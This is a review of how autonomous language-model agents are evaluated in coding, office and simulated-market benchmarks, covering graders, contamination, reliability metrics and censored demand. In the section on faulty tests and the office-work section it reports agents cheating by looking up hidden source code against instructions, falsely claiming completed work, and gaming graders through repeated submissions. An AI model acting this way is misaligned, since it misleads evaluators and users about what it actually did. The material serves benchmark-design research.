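# Evaluating autonomous language-model agents in markets and other changing environments

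## What an agent evaluation consists of and what work it has covered

In an agent evaluation, a language model uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, and a scoring rule gives the result a numerical score. AI companies and outside researchers run these tests to compare models and to judge whether a system is ready for a given use.

The jobs differ a great deal. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's January 2026 guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent repairing a login page that lets people in when they leave the password field empty. The agent reads the login code, changes it and runs the tests. The repair works if the page then rejects an empty password. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices.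 No single action completes this job, and the score is the bank balance on the last day of the simulated year.

### The parts of a test

An *agent* is a language model that acts over many steps by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is a function, such as one that edits a file or sends an email, that the model calls by writing out its name and inputs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the paper on the first version of the vending simulation, describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model receives its instructions and the recent history, picks a tool, gets the result, and picks again. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on. In the login repair, this is a code repository, and in the vending business, it is the machine, storeroom, suppliers and customers. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory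 and limits.

A vending run might begin as follows. The tools and delays come from Backlund and Petersson's simulation, but the goods and quantities are only illustrative.

| Tool call | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|
| `ai_web_search`: drinks wholesalers near the machine | Names and email addresses |
| `send_email`: request for a price list | Confirmation |
| `wait_for_next_day` | Morning notice: no sales, one new email with prices |
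| `send_email`: order for 60 cans, with delivery address and account number | Confirmation |
| `wait_for_next_day`, several times | Email: the cans have reached the storeroom |
| `run_sub_agent`: put 40 cans in the machine at $2.50 each | Report that the machine now holds 40 cans |
| `wait_for_next_day` | Morning notice: 7 cans sold |

The sub-agent is a second model that stands in for the person who would visit the machine. A record of the login repair would consist almost entirely of calls to read files, edit one of them and run the tests.

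A *run*, which Anthropic's guide calls a "trial", is one complete attempt by an agent in an environment, from start to final score. A model can behave differently each time, so evaluators do several runs, and Andon Labs averages the results of five. A *grader* is the logic that scores a run. For the login repair, it can be two short programs that check that the page rejects an empty password and a missing one. For the vending machine, it reads the bank balance. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation. Anthropic also points out that the score reflects the model and the harness together.

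The last part is the *baseline*, a simple strategy, program or person whose result evaluators compare with the agent's. A pass on the login repair is informative without a baseline, but a bank balance is much less so. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard with a mean of $15,515, about 31 times the starting sum, but readers cannot tell from that figure alone whether a plain restocking rule would have earned more. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote such a rule for *AutoVend*, a vending simulation from October 2026, and it beat four of the five models they tested. Backlund and Petersson used a human baseline, a person who played for five hours and ended with $844. Because only one person played, and only once, the result is a rough reference point and does not show how much human results vary.

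### Hidden state, action, observation and reward

The partially observable Markov decision process fits both jobs. A Markov decision process models repeated choice. At each step the world is in some state, the decision maker takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. In the partially observable version, the decision maker sees only an observation that carries some information about the state.

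Shi and colleagues define these parts for a business of 20 vending machines that share one warehouse. The business starts with 40,000 yuan in cash and has 180 simulated days to trade. The state consists of the date, the cash, the stock, the orders on their way, the products and prices in each machine, and the conditions that govern demand. An action is a single tool call. The observation is what that call returns, plus a daily summary of the business. It never includes the demand model's settings or the sales lost because a shelf was empty.

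Those omissions make the problem hard. If a machine holds 12 bottles of water and sells all 12, the sales record is the same whether 12 customers wanted water or 30 did. The agent can find out only by stocking more, which means placing an order that takes three days to arrive and paying 35 yuan for a site visit. It also has to learn how customers respond to price by changing prices and watching sales. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which simulates a software start-up over 500 days, hides customer satisfaction and willingness to pay, so the agent has to work them out from cancellations, support tickets and complaints on a simulated social network.

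*AutoVend* calculates reward from net assets, which are cash plus unexpired stock valued at cost. Buying 24 cans at 3 yuan each moves 72 yuan from cash to stock and leaves net assets unchanged. Selling a can for 5 yuan adds 2 yuan, and letting one expire subtracts 3. Final net assets equal the starting sum plus the daily changes, so each day's change can serve as that day's reward. A different definition would change what a good agent does. Andon Labs counts only the bank balance at the end of the year, so a large order in the final week lowers the score unless the goods sell in time. *AutoVend* would credit the unsold goods at cost.

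In the same terms, the state in the login repair task is the contents of the repository. The agent can open any file, so little is hidden from it except perhaps the grader's tests. The reward is zero until the grader runs, and then it is one or zero.

### Episodic, continuing, dynamic, market-like

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a simulated year of running online shops, divides agent benchmarks into episodic and continuing tasks. The distinction comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An *episodic* task ends when the agent reaches or misses a stated goal. SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in open-source software, is episodic. A *continuing* task has no goal that ends it, and its score is what has accumulated when the test stops. Running a shop and managing a portfolio of shares are continuing tasks.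 Episodic tasks can also be long, and the paper counts among them a benchmark in which agents spend 12 to 72 hours in one environment.

Evaluators have to choose an end date for a continuing task, and an agent that knows the date can plan for it. In its best run on *CEO-BENCH*, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of 500, but it still finished with $11.3 million, the second-best result of any model. The score counts only final cash and leaves out what the company would be worth after day 500. A real owner would probably have wanted the company run differently.

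Researchers use the word *dynamic* for two properties. Shi and colleagues use it for simulations where costs accrue and the environment changes whether or not the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks in a simulated smartphone, uses a stricter definition, under which time must also pass while the model is still thinking. One of its tasks is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody has answered after three minutes. By that standard, Froger and colleagues class most earlier benchmarks, including the first *Vending-Bench*, as environments that change only when the agent acts. *Vending-Bench* is dynamic in the first sense but not the second, because its fees and customers arrive whatever the agent has done that day, but the day passes only when the agent calls a tool. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) makes the same distinction as *Gaia2*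 and notes that coding is static by nature, since a repository stays the same until the programmer changes it.

The weaker property already matters in business simulations, because an idle agent loses money. The stricter one matters in a live market, where prices can move between a question and its answer. Some simulations fall in between. In *E-Commerce Bench*, checking a balance takes 10 minutes of a 600-minute simulated working day and opening a store takes 60, but the agent's thinking uses no simulated time.

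A *market-like* environment changes on its own, contains parties with their own interests, and pays or charges the agent for repeated decisions. *Gaia2* changes on its own but is not market-like, because its agent has no balance that carries over from one decision to the next. In *E-Commerce Bench*, by contrast, about a quarter of the suppliers are fraudulent, and a bad purchase in March leaves the agent less money to spend in April.

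### Which occupations the benchmarks cover

Most benchmarks still test episodic work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, March 2026) measured how far this had skewed the field. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. A benchmark qualified if the agent worked in an interactive environment and at least some tasks resembled real work.

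The team compared the benchmarks against O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks and activities. They used it to build one classification by domain, running from 23 job families down to single tasks, and one by skill, ending in 41 activities such as getting information. They sampled 10,288 tasks, drawing from each benchmark until new examples stopped adding categories. GPT-5 then labeled each task description with the categories it touched. On 90 examples that people checked by hand, agreement was 90.9 percent for domains and 89.3 percent for skills. Federal statistics supplied the number of workers in each occupation and their median pay.

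Computer and mathematical work had by far the most examples, though it accounts for only 7.6 percent of US employment. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the study's project page, leads with the 92.4 percent of employment that lies elsewhere. That figure is too harsh a criticism of agent benchmarks, because much of that employment is physical work that no software agent could do. The stronger criticism is that benchmarks neglect fields where most of the work is digital. By the team's count, 88 percent of management work is digital, yet management supplies 1.4 percent of the benchmark examples. The figures are 70 and 0.3 percent for legal work, and 71 and 0.7 percent for architecture and engineering. Management looks even more neglected when occupations are weighted by total pay.

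The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. Their tasks cluster on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment when each skill is weighted by its importance in each job. Hardly any tasks involve interacting with other people, although most occupations require it. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders favour work that is easy to specify in writing and easy to check. That is plausible, and it would also explain why none of the 43 benchmarks has an agent run a business over simulated months, a gap the team does not discuss, although *Vending-Bench* had been public for a year.

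The study ends with three principles for benchmark design. The first is coverage, which means building benchmarks for digital but neglected domains such as management and law, or else aiming for breadth. The second is realism. The study found that 27 percent of tasks require a single skill, only 8.5 percent span more than three domains, and machine-generated tasks were often the narrowest, so it recommends that generated tasks follow the mix of skills found in real jobs. The third is granular evaluation, which means scoring intermediate steps as well as the final result. The business simulations published since March partly address the first principle, at least for management.

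The coverage figures depend heavily on which benchmarks a team admits and how freely it assigns them to categories. Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain classification (56.5 percent) and 35 of the 41 activities in the skill classification (85.4 percent), where one matching example is enough to count a category as covered. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks, many of them plain question sets, to O\*NET's 41 work activities and found only 24 covered. The other 17 were physical and managerial. "Developing objectives and strategies" counted as covered because of two benchmarks, one of them the bar exam for lawyers. The shortage of managerial work appears in both studies and is a safer finding than the percentages.

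Part of the problem is dividing jobs into tasks at all. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) observe that a benchmark may cover only a small part of an occupation but be named after the whole profession. They also note that the same task can belong to different jobs. Compiling a table from reports, for example, may complete an analysis or serve as a check in an audit. They propose labelling benchmarks by 18 broader work activities instead.

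Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, examine the use of O\*NET to estimate how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could speed up. Their objections apply here too, because both methods start from the same lists. The lists describe American workplaces and leave out tacit knowledge, relationships and the order in which work flows from one step to the next. They also age, and *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), an earlier study by some of the coverage study's researchers, acknowledges that some of the task requirements may be out of date. Lund and colleagues also warn about using models as raters, because mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 when three newer models applied the same published rubric. Wang's team used a single model for its mapping, and fewer than 1% of the sampled tasks were checked by hand.

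Another gap affects market-like work. Wang and colleagues rate a task's complexity by counting its steps. They leave out how the steps depend on one another and how much the environment changes, because task descriptions seldom contain enough information to estimate either. One-page briefs to run a shop for a day and for a year could therefore fall into the same categories, although only the year-long task requires the agent to deal with the consequences of orders it placed months earlier.

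## How benchmarks for software and science tasks are built

Software suits this kind of testing because programmers already keep the records it needs. They describe a bug, write a change that fixes it, and often add tests that fail without the change and pass with it. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned such records into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. Most later coding benchmarks use the same method or a version meant to fix its flaws.

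### From a bug report to a graded task

The records come from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. An *issue* there reports a fault or asks for a feature. A *pull request* proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues worked in six steps:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in Python.
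2. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests.
3. They ran those tests before and after applying the accepted fix. They dropped a task if no test went from failing to passing, or if the software would not install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.
4. For each task they froze the code as it stood before the fix, and held back the fix and its tests.
5. They gave the model the issue and the frozen code. The model wrote a patch, which is a file listing the lines to change.
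6. They applied the patch and ran the hidden tests.

A *fail-to-pass* test fails on the frozen code and passes after the issue is fixed. A *pass-to-pass* test passes before and after the fix, and catches a repair that breaks something else. A patch has to pass every test of both kinds. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official grading service, which runs each patch in a container, a sealed environment with fixed versions of all the software, so the same patch should get the same result every time.

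The average issue is 195 words long and the average codebase has 438,000 lines, but the accepted fix edits only about 33 of them. In 2023, a search program chose which files to show the model, and the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. Today's agents search, edit and run the code on their own.

One task comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. The issue is that Django accepts usernames that end with a line break. It checks them against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which allows letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break. The accepted fix, shown in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The table shows how four attempts would fare against one illustrative test of each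 kind.

| Agent's change | Fail-to-pass: reject "maria" plus a line break | Pass-to-pass: accept "maria@example.com" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Passes | Not solved |
| Replace `$` with `\Z` | Passes | Passes | Solved |
| Allow only letters and digits | Passes | Fails | Not solved |
| Keep the pattern and check for line breaks separately | Passes | Passes | Solved |

The last attempt passes even though it differs from the accepted fix, because the tests check what the code does. The method works well only when the hidden tests do this, and many do not.

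### Rebuilding a whole program

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) extended the method from small repairs to complete programs. The agent gets a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the user documentation. It has to write source code, in any programming language, that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

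Many of these projects had no tests that check the program from the outside, so the team had an agent with access to the source code write them. The agent ran the original program on many inputs and recorded the results as tests. It tracked which lines of source code the tests exercised and wrote more tests to reach the rest. A checking program flagged weak tests, such as those that only confirm that the program exits without an error, and the agent revised them. The team then threw out every test that the original program did not pass reliably and every test that a dummy program could pass. The check for weak tests reduced the share of tests that the dummy passed from 18.5 percent to 3.7 percent on average.

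The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. In a sample of 100 projects, these generated tests ran 79.7 percent of the source lines on average, compared with 56.8 percent for the projects' own tests. That comparison slightly overstates the generated tests' advantage. On 12 projects whose developers had written tests of the whole program, the developers' tests covered slightly more than the generated ones, 66.1 percent compared with 62.2 percent. Coverage also measures only whether a line ran, and a test can run a line without detecting that its result is wrong.

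Each agent has 1,000 steps, six hours and no internet access. The step and time limits explain few of the failures, because agents submitted their work before reaching either in 98.1 percent of the 1,800 runs. GPT 5.4 stopped after a median of 17 commands. No model passed all the tests on any task, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the tasks. But about a week after the release, a GPT model solved its first task, as Vincent Chen noted when interviewing Yang for the data company Snorkel AI.

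Some tests required knowledge that an agent could not have. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* reports that the tests for seqtk, a program for biological sequence data, cover two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that are missing from the agent's documentation. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and reported no such tests. This counterexample shows that the audit missed something, but not how common the fault is. The likely cause is that the agent writing the tests could see source code that was hidden from the agent taking them.

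Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* addresses such problems with 50 new tasks instead of repairing the original 200. Five models make up to 15 separate attempts to write tests for each program, and Vetto then removes tests that check behaviour already covered, because duplicates distort partial credit. If 100 of a program's 500 tests checked the same help message, an agent could earn a fifth of the marks by copying it. Other agents search the workspace for leaked source code, try to earn marks without doing the work, and repair the faults they find. Human reviewers settle unclear cases and decide which tasks to accept.

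### Grading research

Research tasks seldom come with tests, so science benchmarks need other ways to grade answers. MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in 2024, uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent receives the training data and submits predictions for examples whose answers it cannot see. The grader scores the predictions with the competition's own formula, finds where that score would have placed among the human entrants, and awards a bronze, silver or gold medal if it is high enough. Evaluators therefore get a human baseline without having to collect new human results. In 2024 the best agent won a medal in 16.9 percent of the competitions.

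*EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reached 85.71 percent on a subset of MLE-bench, where the previous best was 71.43 percent. These figures equal six sevenths and five sevenths, so the subset may be very small, and neither is comparable with a score on all 75 competitions. The system keeps the grading program and any test data outside the agent's workspace. The agent can submit a solution and receive a score, but it cannot open the grader or edit the official results. This prevents direct tampering, but an agent can still submit repeatedly and tune its solution to the scores, so an evaluator also has to limit submissions or keep a final test set on which the agent gets no feedback.

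PaperBench (2025), from OpenAI, asks agents to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. A replication can't be scored by comparing a single number, so OpenAI wrote a rubric for each paper with the help of its authors. Each rubric is a tree whose smallest items are yes-or-no requirements, 8,316 across all the papers, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it. Suppose one experiment gives a weight of 2 to correct code, 1 to running it, and 1 to matching the published result. An agent that writes and runs the code correctly but gets a different result earns three quarters of the marks. A language model marks the attempts because experts could not check thousands of items for every run, and OpenAI built a separate set of human-marked attempts to measure how often the model marks correctly. The best agent scored 21.0 percent in April 2025, but that result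 is little guide to how the models of late 2026 would perform.

AstaBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has more than 2,400 problems covering literature search, coding, data analysis and complete research projects, with a different grader for each kind. All agents can use the same search tools over the same dated collection of papers, so none gains an advantage from newer papers or a better search engine. The leaderboard reports cost next to the score. An average over such different problems is hard to interpret, and the separate scores are more useful to someone choosing an agent for one kind of work.

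Terminal-Bench-Science is a more recent benchmark from the team behind Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. Working scientists contributed 70 tasks from their own research. Claude Opus 5 solved 30.0 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 22.4 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

### Checking the database after office work

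The software company Sierra built tau-bench (2024) to test agents that serve customers of a shop or an airline. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written policy. The agent changes records rather than producing code or predictions, so the grader compares the final database with the one that correct service would have produced.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of the same type, ThinkingBox, which they present in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one task in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. The simulated guest gives the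 booking reference only if the agent asks for it. To pass, the agent must finish with the preference on the booking, the ticket marked as solved, and every other record correct. A judge model also checks whether the agent told the guest that the room is subject to availability.

The agent may look up records in any order, since the order isn't graded. It fails if it tells the guest the request is in place but never saves it. Such false reports are a real risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted finished work every time, but only 44 percent of that work passed an outside check.

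ThinkingBox scores each check one or zero and multiplies the scores, so a single failed check fails the task. Its simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones in that they cooperate and never change their minds about what they want.

### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent issue refunds needs to know how often the agent gets them right, and also whether it will get the same task right again tomorrow. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

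- the chance of success in all k tries is pᵏ, which researchers write as pass^k;
- the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which they write as pass@k.

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 0.43 chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all of eight tries. Its chance of succeeding at least once is almost exactly 1.

The formula applies to one task at a time, so an evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. Suppose agent A has a 90 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, while agent B always solves 90 of them and never solves the other 10. Both average 90 percent on a single try, but over eight tries A's score falls to 43 percent and B's stays at 90.

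Li and colleagues ran each of the 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of individual tries. It passed all 20 tries on 241 tasks (47.5 percent) and averaged about 36 percent on the rest. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all 20 tries on only about 0.03 percent of them. These ThinkingBox results from Microsoft and from Li and colleagues show that agents with nearly the same average can differ widely in reliability.

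| Model | One try | At least one of 20 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 have almost the same success rate on a single try. Over repeated tries, Kimi solves more of the tasks at least once, but Opus repeats its successes far more often.

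Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all k tries. With a limited number of runs, raising the observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, an unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k of the successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose k of all the runs. For 18 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, this is 43,758 / 125,970, or 35 percent, while 0.9⁸ is 43 percent. To estimate pass^20, an evaluator needs at least 20 runs of each task.

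Jarmak advises choosing the measure that counts failures as they would count in actual use. Pass@k, which requires at least one of k tries to succeed, suits a programmer who can test several patches and keep the best one. Pass^k, which requires all k tries to succeed, is better for refunds, where a single wrong payment costs money. A coding leaderboard from Snorkel AI (2026) reports success on one try, on any of three and on all three, so readers can use the measure that fits their case.

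### Faulty tests, leaked answers and weak graders

In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 that looked fair. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became the usual way to report coding ability. The programmer Simon Willison counted 231 tasks from Django among the 500, so the sample was narrow from the start. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 percent, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark.

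OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests imported the function `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so the tests would crash on a correct fix that used any other name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the issue did not describe.

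The 59.4 percent applies to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model struggled with them. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the whole benchmark. That is still enough to make comparisons between leading models unreliable. An agent that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent, only three points above the best result at the time.

Automatic construction tends to let such tests through. *SWE-bench* requires a test that fails before the fix, but a test can fail just because it calls a function that does not exist yet. *SWE-Factory* (2025) calls this pattern "error2pass" and advises leaving out such tasks because they make models look worse than they are. Builders still automate because it is cheap. The *SWE-Factory* system turned 269 of 671 issues into working tasks at an average cost of $0.045.

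Contamination, by contrast, raises scores, because the issues and fixes are public and models train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they remembered. Given only the number of the Django username task, Gemini 3 Flash recited the issue, the old pattern and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the fixes for other tasks. The models might have solved these tasks without remembering them. Stronger evidence is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the issue did not, and the Django version that may have introduced it. Tests on past share prices have the same problem, because a model may remember what the market did.

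OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, and then withdrew that advice as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. A review by agents and researchers judged 27.4 percent of them broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. In one broken task, the instructions show a line of text that begins with one space, while the hidden tests require two. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Even by the lower estimate of broken tasks, at most 72.6 percent were sound, so a model scoring 80.3 percent must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have guessed or remembered what the tests required, or benefited from tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes.

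Agents can also cheat. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access on *ProgramBench* and told them not to cheat, a panel of nine judge models flagged 36 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's tasks, mostly because it had looked up the original source code. The rates were 21 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 20 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 1 percent for GPT 5 mini. These rates are rough because the judges disagreed with each other on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks for the three models with high rates. Yang and colleagues concluded that cutting off internet access is safer than trying to detect cheating.

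*Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey from November, still describes SWE-bench Verified as a more reliable version of the original SWE-bench. It is more reliable, and it can still separate weak models from strong ones, but it can no longer rank the leading models. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which should include the audit's results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

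Newer benchmarks try to avoid these faults, at some cost:

- DeepSWE uses real codebases but has people write new problems and tests for them, so no public fix exists to remember. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 70 percent.
- Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades a change against a weighted list of criteria, and gives zero to any change that fails an essential one. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5 percent in October, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8. Cognition sells a coding agent of its own.
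- Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 38.8 percent. Private code limits leaks, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the tests, and with only ten tasks, one unusual task can shift a score by several points.

### What the recipe needs

Every benchmark here starts each run from the same state. *SWE-bench* fixes the version of the code, ThinkingBox loads the same bookings and tickets, and a Kaggle competition has a fixed set of data. After that, only the agent's actions and, in customer service tasks, the replies of a simulated customer with a fixed goal can change the situation. If two agents get different results, the evaluator can rule out that one faced an easier situation.

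This method also requires that a grader be able to recognise success. For the username task, someone could write down the correct behaviour before the run. The quiet room task has a correct final database. PaperBench has to break success into thousands of smaller judgements, but the researchers who wrote a paper can still tell what a replication should contain. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro show how often benchmark builders fail to define success correctly, even for short, well-documented repairs.

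Finally, a benchmark has to be easy to reset, because one run is not enough to judge whether an agent is reliable. Running 507 tasks 20 times each takes 10,140 conversations per model. ThinkingBox can handle this many because it creates a fresh copy of the records for every run and deletes it afterwards. Many runs can therefore go on at once, and a mistaken refund in one does not affect the others.

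## What changes when the agent operates in a market

Software and office benchmarks rely on a fixed starting state, a clear way to recognise success and an easy reset. An agent that runs a shop or trades shares works under different conditions, and each difference undermines a particular part of this evaluation method.

### No finish line and no pause

A grader can pass a repaired login page if it rejects an empty password, but no particular bank balance marks a business as finished. The grader can only record an amount, so evaluators have to decide which assets count. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan and colleagues count the bank account, the seller's wallet on the sales platform, and revenue that the platform has yet to release. They leave out unsold stock, which *AutoVend* counts at cost.

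Without a goal, nobody can say in advance how cautious a good agent should be. Three of the 18 models that Fan and colleagues tested kept at least ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners held the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. Small reserves worked well in that simulated year, but they might not in a year with worse shocks.

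The environment also changes while the agent waits. In the vending business that Shi and colleagues simulate, an idle agent still pays 4 yuan a day in rent for each of 20 machines. Over 180 days that comes to 14,400 yuan, or 36 percent of its starting cash. Looking things up can also take a lot of time. In *E-Commerce Bench*, an agent that checks its bank balance, its warehouse and one store every morning uses 30 simulated minutes a day, or more than 18 working days a year.

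Prices in a live market keep changing between an agent's decisions. In *LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five models traded US shares and cryptocurrencies for about 30 days. They traded with pretend money at real, current prices, which is called *paper trading*. Each agent made decisions every four hours, and its holdings gained or lost value in between.

### Money that comes back late

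A coding agent can run the tests a minute after changing the code, and the grader can check the result as soon as the agent stops. Business decisions often take weeks to show their effect. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen et al.) includes such delays. Customers pay on billing cycles, research takes days or weeks, and mistakes show up later as cancellations and a worse reputation.

In one *E-Commerce Bench* order, an agent buys 40 units of an accessory for ¥2,447, pays the supplier in full that day, and gets no cash back until day 16. The goods arrive, customers buy them, and the agent ships them. The platform then takes its commission and holds the rest of the revenue for nine days, paying any refunds out of it. After that, the money moves to the seller's wallet, and the agent has to withdraw it to the bank before using it to pay bills.

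In the simulation, an agent goes bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance. Suppose an agent starts with ¥100,000, opens four stores at ¥500 each, and spends ¥97,880 on stock, the price of 40 such orders. Each store costs ¥100 a day to run, which is within the simulation's range. If we ignore storage and shipping costs, the agent's balance changes as follows.

| Day | Event | Bank balance |
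|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the stores and pays for the stock | ¥120 |
| 2 | First daily charge of ¥400 | −¥280 |
| 11 | Tenth charge, and tenth day below zero | −¥3,880, bankrupt |
| 16 | First revenue would have arrived | |

Even if the agent chose good products and sold every unit at a profit, it fails five days before the first money arrives. Similarly, two of GPT-5.5's five runs went bankrupt on day 17, before any revenue had reached the wallet. The model still had the third-highest average of the 18 models, at ¥702,000, so its other three runs must have averaged more than ¥1 million.

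Across all 90 runs, Fan and colleagues counted 177 days on which an agent's bank balance was negative. On 66 of those days, the agent could have covered the shortfall by withdrawing money already in its wallet.

These delays prevent evaluators from cutting a business into short tasks and grading each one. On day 10, a shop that has bought well looks much like one that has wasted its money. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified has 500 separately graded tasks, while a simulated year of trading produces one final balance, and every decision in the year may have contributed to it.

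### Sales that leave no record

An agent usually gets an error message when a software test fails, but not when a shop it runs loses sales by selling out. If a shelf holds 20 units and 30 customers each want one, the shop records 20 sales, and the agent never sees the 10 it lost.

Statisticians call such records *censored*. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) examines them in the newsvendor model, in which a seller chooses how much to stock before knowing demand and loses money on both leftovers and missed sales. The seller observes only its sales, which are the smaller of demand and stock, so its earlier stocking decisions determine how much it can learn about demand. A seller that treats sales as demand will underestimate demand.

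The error can also compound. Suppose demand is 10 units on half of all days and 30 on the other half, for an average of 20. A shop that stocks 20 units a day sells 10 on quiet days and 20 on busy ones, for an average of 15. If the agent mistakes 15 for average demand and stocks that amount, average sales fall to 12.5. If it cuts its stock again to 12.5, they fall further. The agent's records then show a steady decline even though demand has not changed.

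If the shop has never stocked more than 20 units, collecting more records of the same kind won't show whether busy days bring 21 customers or 60. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) therefore keeps every pattern of demand that the records allow, instead of picking one. It also cites work by Hssaine and Sinclair on patterns that differ only above the largest amount the seller ever stocked, where no method can avoid all of the loss. Overstocking for a while would reveal more about demand, but in *AutoVend* goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and the fine for selling an expired one is 1,000 yuan.

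Unclear feedback can also hide a bad supplier. Some of the fraudulent suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* deliver defective goods, which customers return. The simulation mixes all units of a product in the warehouse, so the agent cannot tell from the return rate which supplier sent the defective ones. Agents often went back to suppliers that had cheated them. Of 1,141 agreements with fraudulent suppliers, 943 were for a product that the agent agreed to buy from the same supplier at least twice.

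Auditors of software benchmarks treat missing information as a defect, but in a business simulation, part of the agent's task is to find out what the records omit. The designer has to make sure that an agent can do this with reasonable effort, which is not always possible. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their simulation cannot isolate customers' price sensitivity even in a full year of trading, because four other hidden factors affect the same sales figures.

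### Opponents, luck and months that happen once

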